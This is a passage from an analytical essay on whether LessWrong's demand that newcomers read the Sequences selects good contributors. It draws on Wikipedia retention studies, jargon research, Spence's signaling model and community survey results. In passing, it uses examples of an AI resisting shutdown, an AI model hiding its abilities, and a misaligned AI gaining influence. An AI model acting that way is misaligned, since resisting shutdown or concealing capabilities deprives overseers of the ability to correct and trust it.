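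### What happened to newcomers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia offers much better evidence of what rejection does to newcomers. The number of active editors on the English-language edition grew rapidly until 2007 and then began to fall. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), Aaron Halfaker and three co-authors investigated whether newcomers had become worse or were being treated worse. They sampled people who joined in different years and judged by hand whether each person's first edits were attempts to help. Then they checked whether other editors had undone those edits, and whether the newcomer was still editing months later.

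The share of well-meaning newcomers to Wikipedia stayed roughly stable while retention fell. But established editors were undoing more of newcomers' first edits, often with semi-automatic tools built to fight vandalism, and newcomers whose edits were undone were less likely to stay. The researchers suggested that Wikipedia's slogan about anyone being able to edit now needed to be narrowed to anyone who understood the norms, got past a wall of impersonal rejection and still wanted to volunteer.

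LessWrong's checklists, stock messages and detection software resemble those tools, so it probably loses some willing people in the same way. The Wikipedia evidence is observational, though, and people whose edits were undone may have been less committed anyway. LessWrong also needs far fewer writers than an encyclopedia, which depends on a vast number of small contributions and suffers when volunteers leave. LessWrong's moderators had more submissions in 2025 than they could comfortably handle, so the site can lose many newcomers without shrinking. The loss would matter mainly if some of them had unusual knowledge to offer.

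Someone could study this on LessWrong by rating rejected first posts and checking whether their writers ever came back. Anyone can rate the posts, because they are public. But they are listed without their writers' names, so only the moderators could easily check who came back.

### How the Alignment Forum admits people

The Alignment Forum has no reading test either. Its members and moderators can copy over any LessWrong post they think is relevant and good enough. Someone who contributes consistently good work may eventually become a member. One commenter complained that the standard for copying a post was unclear, and asked whether a writer could do anything except post and wait. An administrator had said that the relevant people usually looked at new posts within a day.

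An established alignment researcher can become a member of the Alignment Forum on the strength of their work, even if they have never read the Sequences. Someone without contacts in the field must first satisfy LessWrong's moderators and then write something that a forum member notices, which is more likely if LessWrong readers have upvoted it. The reading expected on LessWrong therefore mainly affects people whom no Alignment Forum member knows yet.

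## What does shared vocabulary save members, and what does it cost outsiders?

People who have read the same essays can skip a lot of explanation with each other, which is probably the best practical argument for a common reading list. Yudkowsky gave the theory behind this argument in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), an essay in the Sequences. Inferential distance is the number of steps of explanation between what a listener already accepts and a speaker's claim.

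Yudkowsky thinks people consistently underestimate this distance, and offers an evolutionary reason. Our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people with no writing, so everyone in a band knew nearly the same things. Someone who found an oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis was or why they should drink water. Anyone who made a claim with no obvious support was probably lying or foolish, and Yudkowsky suggests that modern audiences still react this way to an expert who starts a dozen steps ahead of them.

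His example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist finds this persuasive, because physicists have learned from the history of their field, from Newton to Einstein, to value simple theories. Someone without that background hears a mildly interesting remark and wonders why the biologist is so sure. The biologist decides that nonscientists are idiots. To avoid this, the biologist would have to explain why simplicity counts in a theory's favor, but most speakers go back one step when they need to go back two or more.

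The evolutionary story is a guess, and Yudkowsky offers no data for it. But psychologists study a very similar failing under the name "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something you know.

Writers have less to explain when their readers already know the same text. For example, a writer who claims that an AI managing a company's investments might resist being switched off has to explain to strangers why almost any goal would give the system a reason to stay on. On LessWrong, the writer can say "because of instrumental convergence" and move on to what is new.

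But Yudkowsky's advice in the essay was for speakers. He wrote that a clear argument has to start from what the audience already knows or accepts, whereas "Read the Sequences" asks the listener to acquire the background first. That can still be sensible if one long reading replaces hundreds of explanations. Suppose the book takes 40 hours to read and then saves the reader two minutes on every post. At three posts a day, the reader recovers the time after 1,200 posts, or about 13 months. A researcher who only wants to publish one argument and read the replies will never recover it, and researchers from other fields usually start as short-term visitors of this kind.

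Members could also apply the essay when they are the listeners. When a machine-learning researcher's objection seems to skip a step, the missing step may be something everyone in machine learning knows.

### Four kinds of shorthand

Insider shorthand is any word, title or link that stands for an argument the writer assumes the reader knows. William Gasarch, a University of Maryland computer scientist who collects new words as a hobby, reviewed a four-volume selection of LessWrong's best posts of 2019 and listed 26 terms he learned from it (*Review of The Engines of Cognition*, 2022).

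Some of these terms are the titles of essays. "The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics", by Jai Dhyani, is about how people get blamed for a problem because they noticed it or did something about it. In one of its examples, retold by Gasarch, the animal-rights group PETA offered to pay a month's water bills for Detroit families who went vegan that month. PETA was criticized for treating water as a prize, while people who had given Detroit nothing weren't criticized. Members can refer to this argument by the essay's title, but a physicist who hasn't read the essay will think of quantum mechanics.

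Members also use links as rebuttals, for example when a newcomer says that someone can simply unplug a dangerous computer. Posting a link takes a few seconds, but the newcomer may need ten minutes to read the essay and then has to work out which part applies to their argument.

Some of the vocabulary also gives new names to known ideas. "The Curse of the Counterfactual" is the misery of comparing reality with what might have been, which Gasarch had heard called buyer's remorse. A member could fairly object that buyer's remorse is only about purchases, and people who coin a term often have such a distinction in mind. But unless they mention the older name, readers can't judge whether the distinction matters or look up what others have already found.

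The last kind is the allusion to literature or fiction. "Moloch" is a biblical god whom the poet Allen Ginsberg turned into a monster that devours people's minds. Scott Alexander borrowed the name in a 2014 essay for situations that everyone dislikes but no one can escape. Gasarch noticed that most of Alexander's 14 examples have standard names in economics. Some are prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Gasarch also tried to trace a work by C. S. Lewis connected with the essay, but found references to it only on LessWrong. He had learned another allusion, "the Costanza", from an earlier LessWrong collection. It means doing the opposite of what seems right, and is named after a character in the television comedy *Seinfeld*.

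Dhyani's essay, Alexander's essay and the Curse of the Counterfactual are not in the Sequences, so Gasarch would have had to look them up even if he had read all 333 essays in Yudkowsky's book. As members coin more terms elsewhere, the book covers less of what a newcomer needs to follow a discussion.

### A familiar equation under an unfamiliar name

"Conservation of expected evidence" shows how much a label can hold. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI model is hiding some of its abilities. The researcher plans a test that has a 50% chance of turning up something odd, and would raise the estimate to 40% if it did. With H for the hypothesis and E for the odd result, the equation from the example of the programmer's bug gives

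0.3 = 0.4 × 0.5 + P(H | not E) × 0.5

P(H | not E) = (0.3 − 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 0.2.

An odd result and a clean result are equally likely, so if an odd result would raise the estimate by ten percentage points, a clean one has to lower it by ten. The expected change is then 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.

The two changes can differ in size. If the test turned up something odd 90% of the time, and that raised the estimate only from 30% to 32%, a clean result would have to lower it to 12%. The fall is nine times as large as the rise because it is one-ninth as likely.

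Suppose the researcher says that a clean result would also raise the estimate to 40%, because a deceptive model would hide the evidence. Then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the researcher's estimate should be 40% before running the test. A LessWrong member might make this whole criticism by replying "conservation of expected evidence".

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) will also remember its story about Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. In 1631 he wrote that their accusers took an evil life as proof that a woman was a witch, and a good life as proof too, reasoning that witches pretend to be virtuous.

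Besides the law of total probability, LessWrong's wiki entry on "conservation of expected evidence" gives two other standard names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations, which refer to a more general rule. Any of the three would get a trained reader to the idea in seconds. Evidence for a claim can pile up for years, and only the change in belief you expect in advance has to be zero. The LessWrong name may wrongly suggest a total that never changes, as with energy.

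The harm here is small, because the idea takes one line to translate and both the wiki and the AI Alignment Forum have the translation. The LessWrong name is also useful in arguments, since members use it for the mistake of explaining away a negative result, which plenty of people who could derive the equation still make. A trained reader mainly needs to know that a translation exists. Otherwise they may assume the phrase refers to an unfamiliar theory and give up on a sentence whose mathematics they know well.

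### Matching the Sequences to the academic literature

Luke Muehlhauser tried to supply such translations for the Sequences as a whole in September 2012, the month in which Epiphany was campaigning against an endless September. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, listed scholarly work that agreed with the essays but that Yudkowsky had often not cited. Muehlhauser expected the missing citations to make LessWrong's views look more parochial than they were and Yudkowsky's ideas more original. They also made it harder for readers to find related research. The list, which Muehlhauser called preliminary, put the connections into three groups:

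| How easily a reader would see the connection | Subject in Yudkowsky's writing | Academic counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easily | Evolution, quantum physics, probability, cognitive biases | Standard textbooks, and research by Daniel Kahneman and others |
| Less easily | Free will | Compatibilism, the view that people can have free will in a deterministic universe |
| Less easily | The nature of morality | Theories by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Peter Railton |
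| Yudkowsky himself had probably not seen it | A theory of how to decide when others can predict your choice | A theory that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn published in 2003 |
| Yudkowsky himself had probably not seen some of it | Machines that rapidly improve themselves, and machine ethics | Scattered writings from 1947 onward |

Conservation of expected evidence is in the first group, with a note that any textbook on Bayesian probability covers it.

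Yudkowsky disliked the post. Someone on Twitter had concluded from it that the Sequences were mostly unoriginal. He called this false, saying that he had credited his sources on biology and psychology, and that in philosophy, reaching a vaguely similar conclusion is not making the same argument. The comparison with Spohn partly supports him. One commenter found the two decision theories very similar, but pointed out that Spohn had no good argument for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because he did not treat a decision as the output of an algorithm. Yudkowsky also predicted that the list would not get anyone to read the literature, because readers would think LessWrong had already presented it to them.

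Yudkowsky did agree that people introducing LessWrong should cite the standard work on biases, so that they wouldn't sound like "phyg" victims. "Phyg" is "cult" with each letter moved 13 places along the alphabet. Members presumably used this spelling to keep search engines from connecting the word "cult" with the site. Strangers couldn't read it, although Yudkowsky was worrying about how LessWrong looked to them.

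Muehlhauser answered that most people he met overrated the originality of the Sequences, and that a few readers do follow up references and go on to do useful work. Several commenters thanked him for the list. He also added a line to the post saying that most of the content was probably original. Two years later, Yudkowsky gave a lower estimate, that 15% of the ideas were original, though he counted their selection and arrangement as original too.

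Another commenter thought that LessWrong's confidence made it seem parochial, and that citations would not fix this. The commenter gave the example of free will, which members treated as a solved question although only a slim majority of specialists were compatibilists. The commenter could find no discussion of the common objections in the essays. One member replied that the question did have a decisive answer, and praised Yudkowsky's essay "Thou Art Physics" for expressing it compactly. A philosopher joining that discussion would first have to recognize compatibilism without its name, then raise objections that other philosophers have debated for decades. Someone else in the thread complained more generally that critics shouldn't have to redo existing philosophical work to argue with the essays.

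One commenter found it awkward to tell newcomers to a local meetup that the group took most of its ideas from a website, and guessed that half of them would think it was "some wacko internet cult".

### What researchers have measured about jargon

Experiments suggest that jargon can put readers off even when they can look up the terms. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) gave 650 American adults three short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. About half read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and the rest read the same information in plainer words. The jargon group rated ease of reading at 4.57 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.27 for the plain group. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen reader from the plain group would report easier reading than one from the jargon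 group about seven times in ten.

Half of the jargon group could hover over a term to see it defined in the words the plain version used, but they found the paragraphs no easier to read than the other half did. Participants who found the text harder also tended to resist its message more and to see the technologies as riskier.

*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Shulman, Dixon and colleagues, 2020) analyzed how the same 650 people saw themselves afterwards. Jargon weakened their sense of belonging to the science community, and with it their interest in science. Participants also felt less qualified to discuss science, according to Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020). In that article, lead researcher Hillary Shulman described difficult words as "a signal that tells people that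 they don't belong".

Machine-learning researchers may well react differently from Bullock and colleagues' participants, who were paid members of the public reading about subjects they hadn't chosen. Researchers learn new terms all the time, and Shulman herself considers jargon appropriate for scientific audiences. If they do react the same way, a better glossary would not be enough to make LessWrong welcoming. Explanations in the text itself might help more, since participants had to seek out the definitions. The study also did not measure whether people understood the paragraphs. Machine-learning researchers' own ratings of AI safety readings are closer evidence of how they react.

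Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, examined 21,486 articles on caves, which several disciplines study. The more jargon an article had in its title and abstract, the fewer citations it tended to receive from other researchers. The New York Times reported that no article with more than 450 citations had any jargon in its title (*Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?*, 2021).

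Noichl (2021), in *Jargon for Trouble*, tried a similar test on 64,813 philosophy articles, using rare words as a stand-in for jargon. After ten years, articles with plainer titles had about 0.92 more citations than those with more obscure titles, while the average article of that age had 6.45. Noichl suggested that difficult titles may put readers off, or that specialized articles may interest fewer people. In the second case, an author would gain little by changing the words. Noichl called this a weekend project and asked others to check it.

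The evidence is mixed. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* (2015) found that following half of the usual writing advice, including the advice to be brief and clear, was associated with fewer citations. In *On the makeup of high-impact reviews in ecology*, Veresoglou and Agathokleous found that a review's language was related to its citations, but warned that without experiments researchers may misidentify the cause. For example, native English speakers may prefer certain ways of writing but get more citations for some other reason.

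Total citations also mix up insiders with outsiders, and the difference between them matters most for LessWrong. Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Words as Gatekeepers*, separated the two, using 12 million abstracts from 293 subfields. They scored how closely a word belongs to a field with the formula

score = log(P(word | field) ÷ P(word)) ÷ −log P(word, field).

A score of 0 means the word is no more common in the field than elsewhere, and a score of 1 means the word and the field always occur together. Suppose a field supplies one in 300 of all words, and a term makes up one in 1,000 of the field's words but only one in 100,000 overall. The term's score is log 100 ÷ log 300,000, or about 0.37, which is roughly the score of the most specialized words in immunology.

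Lucy and colleagues also used a language model to separate the meanings of common words. "Bias" can mean a voltage in electronics and an error in climate science. Readers may not notice when a familiar word has an unfamiliar meaning, as they would notice a word they had never seen. LessWrong uses many familiar words this way, such as "update" to mean changing how confident you are in a belief.

Jargon was associated with more citations in some fields and fewer in others, but nearly always with less influence on other disciplines. These findings are also correlational, but if the same is true of LessWrong, a writer could do very well there with posts that hardly anyone outside can follow, and karma would not reveal the problem because members award it.

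### When no textbook defines the terms

A member could reply that every technical field has jargon, and that nobody calls medicine a clique for it. Established fields can be just as confusing. *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature* reports that "UA" has 18 meanings in medicine. Old disciplines don't always have a neat list of their terms, either. Martínez and Mammola took their cave jargon from the glossaries of encyclopedias, but Noichl, who hoped to do the same with the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, gave up because philosophers' vocabulary was too large and varied for a single list.

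LessWrong differs more in how a newcomer can learn the terms. A good textbook explains each term before relying on it and includes exercises so readers can check their understanding. A student can therefore learn the subject without having to impress anyone who works in it. The 2015 edition of the Sequences does some of this for Yudkowsky's own terms. For later terms, newcomers have the wiki, search engines and members willing to explain.

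People can also use the vocabulary to show that they belong. Shulman told the science writer Chris Woolston that early-career researchers tend to lean on technical language for this reason. The temptation is probably at least as strong on a forum where newcomers know that moderators and voters look for signs that they have done the reading.

Gasarch's review describes his trouble learning the terms. One essay used "akrasia" without explaining it, and so did the other articles he found on LessWrong. He then learned from Wikipedia that it means acting against your better judgment. He followed a reference for "trained in the Way" to one of Yudkowsky's essays, but the essay never quite defined the phrase, so he had to guess. When he was reading the earlier collection, he couldn't find out from Google what "the Sequences" were.

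But at least ten of the 26 terms on Gasarch's list come from outside LessWrong, including the Allais paradox from economics, connectionism from cognitive science and the Great Divergence from history. Textbooks explain many of these, though no single textbook explains them all. Gasarch had difficulty partly because LessWrong's writers read widely and assumed their readers had done the same.

He still recommended the collection, rating 28 of the 59 essays excellent, 12 good and 19 "meh". He liked the essays on how institutions go wrong, and was glad to see someone spell out the difference between knowing why something works and only knowing that it does, which LessWrong calls "gears-level" and "black-box" understanding. But his example of gears-level understanding was a company that finds correlations in its customer data, which seems closer to a black box by his own definition. A reader can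 apparently look up a term and like it, yet understand it differently from the people who use it.

Gasarch rated the AI essays lowest. He found them long and short on substance, and wanted the authors to try their ideas out and report what happened. One essay, by Paul Christiano, was about whether humans could copy any strategy that a misaligned AI might use to gain influence, and Gasarch wished it had concrete examples. He wondered whether the fault was his own, for being impatient or for not working on AI. Unfamiliar words only interrupted his reading. His main complaint was the lack of experiments, which a glossary would not have fixed.

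By the end of the second collection, he suspected that he had become a LessWronger and that the vocabulary was no longer a problem for him. He would sometimes read a paragraph and think that a "mundane", someone from outside LessWrong, wouldn't understand it. It had taken him nine small volumes to get that far, and he probably enjoys looking up new words more than most professors do.

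## Does a long reading list select serious contributors?

A reading list can filter contributors without teaching them anything, as long as suitable people finish it more often than others do. But "serious" can mean either keen enough to spend 40 hours reading essays or able to say something useful about AI alignment. A forum that selects for keenness also selects for ability only if keen people tend to be more able.

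### When a hurdle sorts people

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows when a difficult requirement will separate two kinds of people. In its model, employers can see how long applicants have studied but not how productive they are, and studying doesn't make anyone more productive. Some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2. The more productive workers find studying half as hard, so an amount of education y costs them y/2 and costs the others y. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

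A less productive worker who meets the requirement ends up with 2 − y*, and does better not to bother if

2 − y* < 1, which means y* > 1.

A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, and will study if

2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, while everyone would study to meet a lower one and nobody would study to meet a higher one. A requirement of 1.9 sorts no better than one of 1.1 and only makes the productive workers study more. So even if finishing the Sequences did separate good newcomers from bad ones, reading the 50 essays of the Highlights might do it just as well.

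The sorting works because studying costs the productive workers less. It would also work if they valued the reward more. For a reading list, a newcomer will finish if the hours, multiplied by what an hour is worth to them, come to less than what acceptance is worth to them. Here are three newcomers, with invented figures:

| Newcomer | Value of an hour | Value of being accepted | Longest list they would finish |
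| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Busy machine-learning researcher | $150 | $2,000 | 13 hours |
| Enthusiast | $20 | $2,000 | 100 hours |
| Casual visitor with little to say | $20 | $500 | 25 hours |

Only the enthusiast finishes a 40-hour list. No length keeps out the casual visitor while letting in the researcher, because the casual visitor will read for up to 25 hours and the researcher for only 13. If the casual visitor valued acceptance at only $100, they would give up after five hours, and a list of about 6 to 13 hours would keep them out and still let in the researcher. The Highlights are at the bottom of that range.

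The researcher in this example is the opposite of Spence's good worker. The reading is a greater burden for them than for other people, and acceptance may well be worth less to them, since they can publish elsewhere. For an enthusiast who enjoys the essays, the reading is no burden. A long list of essays therefore partly selects people who like that kind of essay, and they probably agree with more of the content.

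Forum members also know more about a newcomer than Spence's employers know about an applicant, because anyone on a forum can read what the newcomer has written. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (Spence, 1981) says that most such models start from the premise that employers can't easily see what people are capable of when they hire them, or even soon afterward. *Signaling to Experts* extends Spence's model to firms that differ in how well they can assess a worker directly, and notes that earlier research mostly assumed buyers couldn't do this at all. LessWrong's members gain less from knowing what a writer has read if they are good at judging the post itself.

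This makes a reading requirement hard to justify for a short comment, which a moderator can assess in a minute. It is easier to justify for a 30-page theory of how to control a superintelligent machine, which might take a specialist a day to check properly. An indirect sign of quality would save the specialist time, but a record of published research would presumably be at least as good a sign as familiarity with the Sequences.

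### Why strict churches can thrive

In the 1990s another economist, Laurence Iannaccone, used a related argument to explain why strict religious groups often do well. A congregation is better when everyone sings and volunteers, but people who contribute little still benefit from the enthusiasm of the rest. Odd clothes, food rules and bans on drinking put these people off. Those who remain are among keen members, and may be better off overall despite the rules. The rules also make life outside the group less rewarding, so someone who can't drink with the neighbors has more reason to spend the evening at church.

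Some people on LessWrong are something like free riders, posting half-formed thoughts and leaving others to sort them out. Forty hours of essays would discourage many of them. But members do the reading only once, so it doesn't keep pushing them to take part as a ban on drinking does.

The larger difference is that a church needs committed members, while alignment research needs people who are good at the research, and they may not want to join anything. A machine-learning researcher who posts one strong objection and never comes back shows almost no commitment, but has given the forum more than they took from it. Iannaccone's argument is a reason to screen out such visitors only if the forum values loyalty for its own sake. He also recognized that a church can be so strict that it drives away people it needs.

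### A thousand newcomers

This example again has 1,000 newcomers, 100 of whom would contribute well, but now 50 of the 100 are busy machine-learning researchers and the other 50 are enthusiasts with time to spare. The forum requires the full reading, and 10% of the researchers, 70% of the enthusiasts and 5% of the other 900 people finish it. All of these numbers are invented.

The forum keeps 85 people: 5 researchers, 35 enthusiasts and 45 others. Good contributors are now 40 of the 85, or 47%, compared with 10% before. But the forum has lost 60 of its 100 good contributors, and researchers have fallen from half of that group to an eighth.

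It is easier to see what drives the result by using odds. The odds that a newcomer is a good contributor start at 100 to 900. Good contributors finish at an average rate of 40% and the others at 5%, so

(100 ÷ 900) × (40% ÷ 5%) = 8 ÷ 9,

and 8 good contributors for every 9 others is 47%. The improvement depends only on the ratio of the two finishing rates. In the same way, the balance between researchers and enthusiasts depends only on the ratio of theirs, which is 10% to 70%. A forum can therefore do very well on the first ratio and badly on the second.

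The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

| Who finishes the reading | People left | Good contributors left | Share who are good | Researchers among the good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of researchers, 70% of enthusiasts, 5% of others | 85 | 40 | 47% | 13% |
| The same, but 20% of others | 220 | 40 | 18% | 13% |
| The same, but 40% of others | 400 | 40 | 10% | 13% |
| The same as the first row, but 40% of researchers | 100 | 55 | 55% | 36% |
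| A shorter list: 40% of researchers, 80% of enthusiasts, 15% of others | 195 | 60 | 31% | 33% |

In the third row, unsuitable people finish the reading as often as suitable ones, so it doesn't help select serious contributors. This could happen if the topic attracted many people with strong opinions and a lot of free time. The shorter list in the last row keeps 20 more good contributors than the long list, but it also lets in three times as many unsuitable people.

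Whether that is a good trade depends on who else checks the newcomers. Suppose moderators also review first posts, and approve 90% of the good contributors and 20% of the others, whatever they have read:

- With no reading list, the forum ends up with 90 good contributors and 180 others.
- With the shorter list, it gets 54 good contributors and 27 others, so 67% are good.
- With the long list, it gets 36 good contributors and 9 others, so 80% are good.

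The long list still gives the best mix, but replacing the shorter list with it now removes 18 good contributors along with 18 unsuitable ones. That is worthwhile only if an unsuitable member does as much harm as a good one does good, or if the good contributors who leave are the less valuable ones. In this example, most of those good contributors are researchers.

In the same comparison, whether the long list is better than no list depends heavily on how valuable a researcher is relative to an enthusiast. If the two are equally valuable and there are no moderators, the long list is better when an unsuitable member does at least 7% as much harm as an enthusiast does good (60 good contributors lost ÷ 855 others kept out). With moderators, this threshold rises to 32%, because they would have caught most of the unsuitable people anyway. If a researcher is as valuable as ten enthusiasts, the threshold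 is 54% without moderators and 245% with them. A forum that reviews first posts and badly wants outside experts would therefore do better with no list, unless unsuitable members are extremely disruptive.

No one seems to have published the share of newcomers who finish the reading list. LessWrong marks the posts that logged-in users have read, but reading records can't show which of those who gave up would have contributed well.

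### Do people who finished the Sequences reason better?

LessWrong has used its surveys to test a related idea, that respondents who finished the Sequences reason better than those who didn't. For the largest test, in 2012, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, added five questions to the survey based on mistakes that psychologists had already studied.

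In one of them, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Only 13% of students at a Canadian university answered correctly, compared with 46% of LessWrong respondents.

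Four of the five questions had an answer that suggested less bias. People who had read nearly all of the Sequences gave that answer 75% of the time on average, compared with 67% for those who had read about half and 57% for those who had never heard of the essays. The analyst also combined reading with four other signs of involvement, such as karma and attending meetups. This combined measure predicted better answers about as well as intelligence-test scores did, and it still predicted them after the analyst controlled for those scores.

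This is the best evidence, from about 1,100 people, that finishing the essays goes with better reasoning of some kind. The link was weak, with each of the five signs of involvement accounting for only about 3% to 5% of the variation in people's scores. On the fifth question, which tested whether an irrelevant random number affected people's guesses about the height of the tallest redwood, the most involved members did no better than the least involved.

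These are also the kind of puzzles that LessWrong discusses. The analyst acknowledged that members might know the standard tricks, or might have been good at such puzzles before they arrived. A commenter who had met many members in person said that some were impressively rational in everyday life and about as many were terrible at it, but expected even the second group to ace the test.

The 2024 survey results, published in March 2025, include three newer tests. The survey's organizer wanted to know whether reading the Sequences, attending meetups or going to workshops made people more rational, and called the analysis a fishing expedition. The table compares all respondents with the subset who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences.

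| Test | Everyone who answered | Full readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting: average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.2129 (80 people) | 0.2118 (35) |
| Conjunction: average probability of the tariffs | 36.4% (102) | 36.0% (45) |
| Conjunction: average probability of the cuts | 23.1% (101) | 22.7% (45) |
| Conjunction: average probability of both | 25.9% (121) | 19.1% (48) |
| Consistent values: median error factor (1 is perfect) | 33 (73) | 38 (36) |

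**Forecasting.** A Brier score is the average of (p − x)², where p is the probability a person gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The organizer took six questions from the 2023 survey whose answers were known by then, including whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 by the end of 2024 and whether the Dow Jones index would rise.

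On average, full readers were ahead of the whole group by 0.0011. Calculated from the published averages, the other respondents' mean score was about 0.2138, so full readers led them by 0.002. With so few people, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.017. The median full reader did slightly worse than the median respondent. The best forecaster had read less than a quarter of the Sequences, and the worst had read all or nearly all of them.

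The Sequences may still help with forecasting. A real advantage of less than about 0.03 would have been hard to detect, and 0.03 is nearly as large as the whole group's lead over someone who always says 50%. There were also only six questions, so a person who happened to be pessimistic about OpenAI's schedule could do well without being good at estimating probabilities in general.

**The conjunction rule.** Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either of them is to happen alone:

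P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

The survey's write-up states this rule backwards at one point but applies it correctly. People often break the rule because a detailed story sounds more plausible than a bare claim. To test for this error, the organizer split respondents by whether they were born on an odd or even day of the month. One group gave separate probabilities for a prediction about Donald Trump's tariffs and one about spending cuts by DOGE, his administration's cost-cutting body. The other group gave a single probability that both would come true.

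On average, respondents mistakenly rated both events together as more likely than the cuts alone, at 25.9% to 23.1%. Those who had read the Sequences in full avoided the mistake, giving 19.1% for both and 22.7% for the cuts. These averages imply that everyone else gave about 30% for both and 23% for the cuts, a gap of seven percentage points.

This is the only one of the three results that favors the Sequences. The two kinds of respondent differ by about ten points in how far "both" was above or below "cuts", and a difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in 30. But the organizer ran the same test on six overlapping groups without deciding in advance which one mattered, so one such result isn't very surprising. People who regularly attended meetups also passed, while those who had been in the community for more than five years failed. The Sequences also discuss the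 conjunction fallacy by name, and one respondent said afterwards that something about those questions had seemed fishy.

**Consistent values.** Someone who would swap two bicycles for a laptop, two laptops for a car and two cars for a bicycle can trade their way to having nothing. Economists and philosophers call a set of deals like this a Dutch book. The organizer hid a similar loop in four questions, and the median answers show how it worked:

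- Respondents would pay $20,000 for five extra IQ points, or $4,000 a point.
- They would give up 0.65 of a point to use language models for a year, which makes a year of language models worth $2,600 and a month about $217.
- They valued a month of LessWrong at 0.9 times a month of language models, or about $195.
- Asked directly, they said a month of LessWrong was worth $5.

Someone who gave all four of these answers would be off by a factor of 39. The median respondent was off by a factor of 33 and the median full reader by 38, so people who had finished the Sequences did no better. But the test was rough. The organizer warned that an extra dollar is worth less to people who already have many, and that the wording of the four questions didn't match well. According to *2025 unofficial lw community census request for comments*, the organizer was likely to repeat some tests in the next survey,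 including the conjunction and Dutch-book tests, along with more forecasting questions.

People who have finished the Sequences tend to do better on puzzles about known biases, but there is no good evidence yet that they make better forecasts or have more consistent values. None of these tests measured whether anyone could do alignment research, or even write a good post about it.

### Patience could explain the link

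When LessWrong's developers were redesigning the site in 2017, they interviewed several solid contributors from its earlier years. Most had spent months on the site reading the Sequences before they posted anything. One person involved took this as a sign that something really good happens when people read the essays from front to back. Another commenter suggested instead that people with enough patience or self-discipline to finish a very long book may also be the people who write good posts.

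A simple calculation shows how misleading this could be. Suppose half of all newcomers are patient. Of these, 60% finish the Sequences and 50% write well. Of the impatient half, 10% finish and 10% write well. Suppose also that the essays have no effect on anyone's writing. Among every 1,000 newcomers, 300 patient people and 50 impatient ones finish, and the number of good writers among them is

300 × 50% + 50 × 10% = 155 out of 350, or 44%.

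The other 650 include 200 patient people and 450 impatient ones, which gives

200 × 50% + 450 × 10% = 145 out of 650, or 22%.

People who finish the reading list are twice as likely to write well, although they learned nothing from it. Interviews with successful contributors couldn't reveal this, and they also leave out everyone who read for months and then wrote badly or not at all.

A moderator who only wants good posts may not care whether the essays teach good reasoning or only show who is patient, since patient people are welcome either way. The difference matters a great deal to newcomers, who get something useful from 40 hours of reading if the essays teach them to reason well. If the reading only shows that they are patient, they have spent a week proving something that a carefully written first post would also show.

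An experiment could separate the effect of the reading from the effect of patience. LessWrong could encourage a random half of newcomers to read, then have judges rate everyone's later posts without knowing who had been encouraged. Patience would be equally common in both groups. But most people ignore encouragement, so the experiment would have to be large. Suppose encouragement raised the share who finished by ten percentage points, and finishing raised a person's chance of writing a good first post from 20% to 30%. The two groups would then differ by one percentage point, and the moderators would need about 25,000 newcomers in each to detect it reliably. Paying people to read the Highlights would be more practical. If payment raised the share who finished by fifty percentage points, and the benefit of finishing were as large, about 1,100 newcomers in each group would be enough.

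### Do people value a group more after a hard entry?

Members who finished the reading often say it was worth it, but a 1959 psychology experiment gives a reason to be careful with what they say. Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills recruited college women for a discussion group about sex. To get in, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, some read much milder words, and the rest had no test. All then listened to a recording of the group, which Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could. The women who had gone through the embarrassing test rated the discussion and its participants more highly than the others did.

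The usual explanation is effort justification. People don't like to think they suffered for something worthless, so they decide it was worth having. The explicit passages might instead have made the women more interested in the topic. But in 1966 Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson replaced the reading with electric shocks, and again found that people liked a boring group more after a painful entry. People who received the same shocks for a reason unconnected with joining didn't show this effect.

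Research on real groups gives weaker evidence that harsher treatment brings people closer together. Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas followed several sets of recruits through an American fraternity's months-long hazing and reported in 2022 that they had found little support for the idea. The laboratory studies were also small by today's standards, and their participants heard the groups only on tape.

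The effect may be weaker still for the Sequences, because many readers enjoy them and have no suffering to justify. It is most likely in people who found the book a slog and finished because others told them to. Some of them may then recommend it to newcomers more warmly than they otherwise would. Their recommendations show that they value the community, but are poor evidence that the reading improved their thinking or selects the right people.

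### What people working on AI risk say influenced them

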